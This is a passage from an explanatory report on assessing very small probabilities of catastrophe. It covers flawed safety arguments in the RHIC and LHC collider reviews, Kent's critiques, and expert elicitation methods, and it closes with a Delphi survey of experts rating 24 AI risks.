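Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculation. Multiplying these gives a 98.8% chance that all three are right, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw, most of it from the model. Estimating the three separately shows where more checking would help most.

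A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Lockheed Martin's software supplied figures in imperial units to NASA software designed for metric ones. Such errors can stay hidden for years. Programmers took nine years to find one in a search routine in Java's standard library because it appeared only with very long lists.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954, is an example of model failure. Its designers at the Los Alamos laboratory were leading physicists who knew how much was at stake. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that greatly increased the energy released. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

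Ord and colleagues illustrate theory failure with the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his highest estimate. Kelvin did not account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Neither checking his arithmetic nor building a more detailed model on the same physics would have exposed the error. Theory failure is the hardest kind of failure to put a probability on, because the assessor has to judge how likely it is that something important is still unknown.

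### The strangelet scare at Brookhaven

In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not. He mentioned another possible danger, the strangelet, but called a disaster "not plausible". Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes the irony that Wilczek started a new fear while trying to calm the first.

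A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It could then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and repeat the process until it had converted the whole Earth.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out what a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and even tiny lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to come to rest. A collision would also have to be able to make a strangelet, and the strangelet would have to be negatively charged. Specialists considered each of these unlikely. Strangelets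 are cold compared with the fireball of a collision, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. The reviewers thought these theoretical arguments were enough to rule out a disaster, but because nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter exactly, they looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

Cosmic rays seemed to provide evidence that RHIC's collisions would be safe. These fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had hit iron in the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

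But a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would fly onward at high speed and probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until it formed new stars, which the strangelets would then destroy in explosions resembling supernovae.

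To find an upper bound, let p be the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a typical star would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets. A galaxy has some 2.5 × 10^10 stars, so over 10 billion years strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by half. Strangelets must therefore destroy fewer than 0.0025 stars per galaxy a year, which puts p below 10^-19. With 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the chance of disaster at RHIC is below 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

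Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the full argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the bound.

### Kent's corrections

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the yearly risk were exactly 1 in 500 million, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%. The calculation showed only that an early disaster was unlikely.

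Brookhaven's reviewers made a similar mistake. The first version of their review used the Moon's survival to derive several upper bounds on the risk, each with different assumptions about which collisions make strangelets. They described bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 over RHIC's ten-year life as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent pointed out that no sane person would try to reassure the public by telling them the chance of destroying the Earth was 1 in 10,000.

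He later suggested that they might have mistaken strong evidence against near-certain disaster for strong evidence of safety. On the assumptions behind the 1 in 10,000 bound, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e^-10,000, or effectively zero. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance (e^-1) of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The usual 95% standard would require an expected three strangelets, as in the rule of three, which would raise the bound to 3 in 10,000.

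After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew their reassuring description and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They also refined their calculations, which lowered the bounds by a factor of ten. The table shows the revised results. "Gold" stands for all very heavy nuclei in cosmic rays.

| Collisions on the Moon used as the comparison | Upper bound on disaster over RHIC's ten years |
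|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| "Gold" on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |

The closest match to RHIC's own collisions gives no protection. Jaffe and colleagues took the figure of 1 in 50 billion most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. Those judgements are sensible, but they rely on theory, which the evidence from the Moon was meant to replace. The supernova bound also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted long enough to stop in the Earth might still decay long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that no fully satisfactory bound could rest on observation alone.

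These figures are all upper bounds. Kent stressed that they were consistent with a true risk of zero, as current theory implied. He objected to treating the bounds alone as sufficient reassurance, and argued that even 1 in 50 million was far too high by the standards applied to radiation. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original review, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again based on the revised one. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

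Kent's paper also contained an error. In 2015 he added a note explaining that he had doubled the reviewers' weakest bound when copying it. The error did not affect his argument, but it had stayed in print for over a decade.

### A repair that needed repairing

About five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that reassurance from the Earth's survival ignores the fact that nobody could observe anything else. The same selection effect complicates estimates of natural extinction. To get around it, they argued that if cosmic disasters were frequent, most civilisations should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region of space. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that natural events sterilise a habitable planet less than once in a billion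 years. The Brookhaven review had put natural collisions at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to trigger a disaster, and from this they calculated that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in a trillion a year.

Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the argument contained "a fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive for the 4.6 billion years Earth has existed, so the date Earth formed gives no information about the rate. The argument works only for disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Kent also noted that the factor of 1,000 shrank to 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

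In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They now apply the formation date chiefly to vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, whether or not planets had formed there. For strangelets and black holes, they rely on the survival of other planets and old stars, which could have been destroyed without killing any observers on Earth. This answers much of Kent's first objection, but the 1-in-a-trillion figure still depends on the disputed factor of 1,000.

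### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was by then building the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The public worried mainly that it would create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists' reasons for dismissing this danger had already changed as theory developed. In 1999 Brookhaven's reviewers had calculated that gravity between colliding particles was far too weak to make a black hole. Later work on theories with extra dimensions of space suggested that gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, in which case the LHC could make tiny black holes. A CERN review in 2003 argued that these would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists accept but nobody had observed in a black hole.

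Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if that reply were wrong. They first gave reasons, independent of Hawking's original derivation, to expect the black holes to evaporate. In quantum mechanics, for example, an object created by colliding particles should be able to decay back into particles unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would stop these black holes from decaying.

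If the black holes did not decay, most would still start with an electric charge, because they form from charged particles. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black holes, and their charge would have slowed them until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have survived, so charged black holes cannot be dangerous. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, although both processes rest on similar quantum principles.

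Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this happened anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival would no longer count as evidence. They therefore considered white dwarfs, the extremely dense remnants of stars, which could stop one. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its ordinary one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do serious damage to the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possibility. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

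Giddings and Mangano gave no probability that black holes made in a particle collider would cause a catastrophe, concluding only that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues nevertheless praised the structure of their argument, because each part matters only if the parts before it have failed. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a million. A flaw shared by the arguments would make that chance much higher. The parts of the black-hole argument share some assumptions about gravity and particle collisions, though the evidence from white dwarfs is very different from the theory that black holes evaporate.

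### Three in a million

Physicists at Los Alamos had faced a similar question in the 1940s, when some worried that an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. According to Kent, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined the most likely route, the fusion of nitrogen nuclei in the air. They found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to keep itself going, and less likely still that it would consume the atmosphere. Reactions in steam from the oceans seemed even less dangerous. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

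A numerical estimate appeared later, in a 1959 interview by the novelist Pearl Buck with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis from which anyone could have derived such a figure. Since Compton apparently never corrected the story, Kent inferred that he had probably said it.

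In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe about the puzzle through a colleague. Bethe, who had been central to the original work, thought the analysis was definitive. In his view, it showed that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so it gave no basis for a meaningful statement about probability. He suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

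Bethe was saying that P(X|A) was effectively zero, and Compton's number cannot have been an estimate of it. Neither the analysis nor Bethe's reply gives a value for the chance that the argument was flawed. Konopinski and his co-authors had left that possibility open, and eight years after the war scientists from the same laboratory misjudged the reactions in Castle Bravo. That mistake shows that physicists of this calibre could leave out an important reaction. It doesn't show that the atmosphere was ever in danger, since an error of a factor of two or three matters only if the margin of safety is small. A fair report to a decision-maker in 1945 would have described the physical argument, its margin of safety and the authors' doubts, and left out Compton's figure of three in a million.

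### Objections to the method

The method doesn't forbid everyday actions such as dropping a pencil, even though no argument for safety is ever certain. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so there is no reason to think that dropping it is more likely to lead to disaster than not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument doesn't apply to strangelets, because physicists had described, step by step, how a collision might lead to disaster.

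The method also applies to itself, because Ord and colleagues could have made a mistake. They accept this and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the physicists' 1 in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million still gives

(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. Even strong doubts about the method lower its answer by only a factor of ten.

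Ord and colleagues agree that people can sometimes know tiny probabilities, as in lotteries, and the formula helps to explain why. Suppose a ticket has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning if the drawing machine works, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine is faulty. Unless the owner has some reason to think that a fault would favour this ticket over the others, its chance of winning if the machine is faulty is still 1 in 14 million. P(X|not A) is as small as P(X|A), so the possibility of a fault hardly changes the result. No comparable symmetry limits the chance of disaster when a safety argument for a new experiment fails.

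### The weakest term

P(X|not A) is therefore the hardest part of the formula to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, and the total risk depends heavily on it. With the reported risk still at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000 if P(X|not A) is 1 in 10, but only 1 in 500 million if it is 1 in a million. Error rates in published papers don't help to choose between these values, because they measure how often arguments fail, not how likely X is when they do.

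A flawed argument for safety does not make the danger real. The 1999 claim that colliders could not make black holes came to look doubtful, but that did not make black holes likely, let alone dangerous ones. When an argument fails, scientists can still judge the danger from everything else they know about it, including whether anyone has found a plausible mechanism and how many unlikely conditions it requires. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about their own bounds, arguing that the assumptions needed to invalidate the evidence from the Moon and the stars would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. That is a reason to keep P(X|not A) low, but it depends on how well they understood strange matter. Kent warned that if the theory were wrong, the bounds derived from observation might be wrong too.

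The value also depends on what counts as a flaw. If misprints count, P(not A) is high but P(X|not A) is tiny, because most misprints don't affect the conclusion. Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion lowers P(not A) and raises P(X|not A). An assessor who takes P(not A) from the first definition and P(X|not A) from the second will overstate the risk.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards to find how small P(X|not A) would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For illustration, they assumed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no substantial argument for a value that low and called for more analysis. A particle physicist might reply that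 the list of unlikely conditions is such an argument. Neither side can calculate the number, so it has to come from expert judgement.

### A checklist

Assessors can still make a flaw less likely. Ord and colleagues recommend several checks, which they believe could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, though they offer no measurements to support this. Before accepting a very small calculated probability, a reader can look for the following:

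- Independent arguments. Does the conclusion survive if the main argument fails, as the case against dangerous black holes would if they turned out not to evaporate? Arguments built on different theories and data protect best against errors of theory.
- Replication. Have other people repeated the calculations from the start? This is the best protection against slips of arithmetic and copying, but a team that reuses the original model will also reuse its omissions.
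- A red team. Has someone had the task of showing that the danger is real, while another group makes the case for safety? Kent wrote *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* in the role of such a contrarian team. The critics should have no stake in the project. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked at CERN, and one was Mangano, whose own paper supplied much of the black-hole argument.
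- Predictions about smaller events. Does the same theory or model predict something that people can observe without risking a catastrophe? In their report for that group, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, noted that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of the model behind their argument about strangelets. That test could take place only after the machine had started, so Kent's suggestion of a cautious experimental programme before the full one would make such a check more useful.

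## Asking experts for judgements of small probabilities

When scientists cannot count past cases or calculate a probability, they have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for doing this. Its organisers define the event, choose the form of the answer, pick the experts and, where they can, reward good answers. Each choice affects the result. In one survey, a new form of question lowered the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

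Two large elicitations show how much these choices can differ. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament on existential risks with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what the 272 experts thought of 24 risks from AI.

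### Defining the event

The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as a disaster that killed more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived, according to Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute. The question on nuclear war included deaths from a nuclear winter as well as from the explosions. An expert who overlooked the nuclear winter deaths would have estimated the probability of a less likely event.

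The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Covid-19, with about seven million recorded deaths, passed the Delphi threshold but reached less than 1% of the tournament's. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but did more than $100 billion of damage, so an AI accident on that scale would also have counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

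The two projects' figures look contradictory. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from "dangerous capabilities", one of its 24 risks, at 21.5% if nobody takes extra precautions. The tournament's estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

Much of this gap could come from the definitions. If a disaster at least ten times as deadly is ten times less likely, an event with a threshold 800 times higher is 800 times less likely, and 21.5% becomes 0.027%, which is within the tournament's range. If a disaster at least ten times as deadly is only three times less likely, 21.5% becomes about 0.9%, which is above that range. Nobody knows the right ratio for AI, so nobody can convert one figure into the other. Financial and political harms make the conversion even harder, because the tournament's question covered only deaths.

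Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition was more lenient than the tournament's. They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but the Metaculus question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is a third definition, so the match gives their figures little support.

A scale that covers many kinds of harm can cause problems even within one study. In pilot tests, the Delphi researchers found that some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year, so they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. They left the upper limit of the level below, "severe", at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belonged to neither level. They also accept that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. If two experts both answered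 15%, one could have been thinking of a financial crash and the other of a pandemic. A question about one kind of harm, with one threshold and one end date, avoids these problems, although the organisers then need more questions to cover the subject.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and specialists (6% and 3%).

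The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again. This time it first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

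One explanation is that asking for percentages pushes answers up. Most percentages that people meet, such as election forecasts, lie between 5% and 95%, and 1% may be the smallest that comes to mind. Alternatively, the examples may have pulled answers down, because someone who has just read about lightning and presidents starts from a very small number. Or many respondents may have had no number in mind, believed only that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and written whatever seemed to express that in the format provided.

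The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show which change affected the answers. Researchers could separate the two effects with four versions of the survey, each asking for either percentages or odds and giving examples of either rare or common events. If the examples were responsible, people who saw "0.0003%" for lightning would also give tiny percentages.

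The lower answer is not obviously better. The typical lifespan of a mammal species implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction by 2100, without counting any risk from nuclear weapons or new technology. An answer of 1 in 15 million is over a thousand times lower. Few respondents can have reasoned their way to such a large difference between humans and other mammals.

Repeating a survey in the same format doesn't show whether the format biases the answers either. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that the median estimates of 395 people in the United States were a 1% chance of extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The 100-year figure matches the institute's 5%, but both surveys asked for percentages and could share the same bias. Answers about AI were less consistent. An earlier survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found a median of about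 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, but the most common answer was around 1%.

Nobody has established whether experts share the effect. It is probably weaker among them, because specialists had usually thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. Some of the tournament's participants did use very small numbers. Grilo (2024) analysed their answers in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, and the smallest above zero implies about a 1 in 100 billion chance of extinction by 2100. But a weaker effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the specialists' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's aims for later research.

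Karger and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid asking directly for a tiny probability. The first fixes the probability and asks for the outcome. Instead of estimating the chance that a pandemic kills 800 million people, an expert gives a death toll so high that the chance of a pandemic exceeding it is only 1 in 100, and then does the same for 1 in 1,000. The second breaks the event into steps. If an expert gives each of four steps a 10% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the implied probability of the whole sequence is 1 in 10,000. Like a reactor fault tree, this method can miss routes to disaster. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four answers is half what it should be, the result is 16 times too low.

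Organisers can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent. People sometimes give a war within three years a lower probability than a war in one of those years, but the two answers can't both be right. Someone who sees them side by side can correct one. The same check works for the two formats. If an expert writes 3% and later 1 in a million for the same event, the organisers can show both and ask which one the expert would defend.

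### Choosing the experts

People seldom spend a career on a danger they consider negligible, so specialists on a catastrophe are probably more worried about it than other equally well-informed scientists. Physicists who want their collider to run may be biased towards low estimates of its risk. A low survey response rate can add to either bias.

Suppose 1,000 specialists know a subject equally well. Of these, 200 put the risk at 10% and 800 put it at 1%, so their mean is 2.8%. If 40% of the worried group answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, the organisers receive 80 answers from each group and report a mean of 5.5%. Sending out more invitations won't reduce this bias, because the two groups of answers will grow in the same proportion. The organisers can measure the bias by choosing a random sample of those who did not reply and pressing them for a single answer.

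For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues required experts to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. In the two of their four recruitment channels where they could track responses, 163 of the 826 people they invited (20%) completed the survey. Another channel was a public form for volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned about AI than the wider field, and that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which made the raters of each risk better informed but may also have selected the people most alarmed by it.

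Some panel members worked for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's employees are co-authors, though according to the paper the bank had no influence over the data or their analysis. Anonymous answers protect experts from pressure by colleagues and employers, but they also prevent readers from checking whether people with a stake in the answer gave different estimates, unless the organisers publish separate results for each type of employer.

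Superforecasters have less of a stake in any one danger, and their accuracy has been measured. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that over four years and more than 400 questions, their programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But the organisers had chosen questions about events they thought 10% to 90% likely, such as a government falling within a year. Nassim Taleb, who writes on extreme events, and his co-authors had objected that success on such questions is no evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Tetlock and his colleagues replied that the programme had never claimed it was. They conceded that its methods would probably help less as events became rarer, and that nobody knew at what point they would stop helping.

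Forecasts of very small probabilities are hard to check. The rule of three implies that confirming that events a forecaster rates at 1 in 1,000 are really that rare would take 3,000 largely independent forecasts, with none of the events occurring.

Karger and colleagues expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This short-run record gives no reason to ignore either group, but 38 questions cannot show which is better at judging rare catastrophes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates of the long-run risks.

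The best reason to include generalists is that they are likely to make different mistakes from specialists. Specialists understand the mechanisms, so they can notice a route to disaster that an outsider would miss, but they may give too much weight to their own theories. Generalists are more likely to ask how often similar predictions have come true. Saeri and colleagues used only specialists because they thought comparing 24 technical risks required specialist knowledge, and they accepted that the probabilities might be less well calibrated. Organisers who recruit both groups should publish their answers separately, because a single average would hide any difference between them.

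### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with a scoring rule. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The most common is the Brier score, which measures squared error. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, the version that Karger and colleagues use is

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

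Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is

Log score = ln(f)

A perfect score is again zero, but there is no limit to how bad a score can be. The table compares a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 with one who gives it 1 in a million.

| Forecast and outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, and the event does not happen | 0.000002 | −0.001 |
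| 1 in a million, and the event does not happen | 0.000000000002 | −0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000, and the event happens | 1.996 | −6.9 |
| 1 in a million, and the event happens | 1.999996 | −13.8 |

Even if the event happens, the Brier score gives the two forecasters almost the same penalty, because both put its probability close to zero. The log score then penalizes the one who said 1 in a million twice as much as the other.

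Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Over many such questions, a forecaster who says 1 in a million loses an average of 0.000002 points per question under the Brier rule and about 0.006 under the log rule. Someone who says 50% when the truth is 60% loses about 0.02 points under either rule. The penalty for the thousandfold error is therefore about a third of the penalty for this moderate error under the log rule, but only one ten-thousandth of it under the Brier rule. A forecaster with limited time who is scored by the Brier rule would be sensible to ignore the thousandfold error.

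Under the log rule, understating a small probability also lowers a forecaster's score more than overstating it. Saying 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in a million lowers the score by an average of only 0.001 points, about a sixth of the loss from the opposite mistake. A forecast of zero scores minus infinity if the event happens, and no later success can make up for it. Grilo found that 5 of 157 tournament participants put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for extinction by nuclear war.

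Some researchers would go further and penalise forecasters more for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating it, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues reject this because forecasters would then do best by exaggerating the risk, and decision-makers would no longer know what the forecasters believed. It is better to collect honest estimates and let decision-makers choose how much caution to add.

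Scoring rules can't make up for a lack of evidence. If the event doesn't happen, the scores of the two forecasters in the table differ by only 0.001 points, even under the log rule, so the organisers would need a great many questions to tell which forecaster is more accurate. For human extinction by 2100, any score would also come decades too late to be useful.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

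Karger and colleagues propose a faster reward, called reciprocal scoring. The organisers choose forecasters with good records and divide them at random into two teams that work separately. Each member predicts the other team's median forecast of, for example, the chance that an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. If team A's median turns out to be 2%, the members of team B who predicted 2% get the best score. Everyone can learn the result within days.

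The teams are not directly rewarded for being right about the pandemic. The method works only if each team expects the other to study the evidence and report its best estimate. Each team can then best predict the other's answer by studying the same evidence with equal care. Karger and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasts made this way were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events. That research used short-run questions, and nobody can yet test whether the result holds for forecasts decades ahead.

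Reciprocal scoring rewards two teams for agreeing, even if they agree because they share a misconception. They can also agree without doing any work. If everyone has read Ord's estimate of one in six for an existential catastrophe this century, both teams can predict one in six and score well. The organisers therefore need to prevent collusion and choose questions on which each team will find it hard to guess the other's starting opinion.

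The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose a virologist has good reasons to put the chance of an engineered pandemic at 10%, but expects the other team to say 1%. She will get the best score by writing 1%, and her information will be lost. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's. A large gap between the two would show that a forecaster believed they knew something the others didn't, though the score would still reward only the prediction.

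Another response to slow feedback is to ask about nearer events that bear on the distant one. To choose them, Karger and colleagues use an "evidence ratio". Forecasters estimate the chance of the catastrophe twice, first supposing that a nearer event A has happened and then supposing that it has not. The ratio is approximately

|mean forecast if A − mean forecast if not A| ÷ average spread of forecasts in the two cases

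where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the forecasters differ. If the two means are 12% and 2% and the average spread is 5 percentage points, the ratio is 2. Whether an AI system passes a demanding test of software engineering might score well. The Boston Red Sox winning the World Series would score about zero, because the result would not change anyone's forecast. A high ratio shows that forecasters expect the nearer event to be informative and broadly agree on what it would mean. They could all be mistaken about that, but when the event resolves, it at least shows which of them predicted it.

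### Twenty-four risks from AI

The Delphi study aimed to compare risks rather than reward individual forecasters, so it did not use scoring rules. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from an MIT database that sorts 1,725 published descriptions of AI dangers into categories. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts gave their first ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw the spread of the panel's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could change their own answers. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

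For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the panel's mean probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

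| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts had only a brief description of the mitigations and may have imagined different policies, so the drop between the two columns does not measure the effect of any particular policy.

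The intervals show how much the mean might have changed with a different draw of similar experts, but not how far the panel as a whole might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, which leaves open whether a 10% risk is tolerable.

Most of the experts expected substantial harm, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. They agreed more closely on who was most vulnerable (AI users and the general public) and who was most responsible for acting (developers of general-purpose AI and governments). For these ratings, the researchers set a strict test of consensus: at least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. They set no such test for the probabilities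 and reported means instead. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists.

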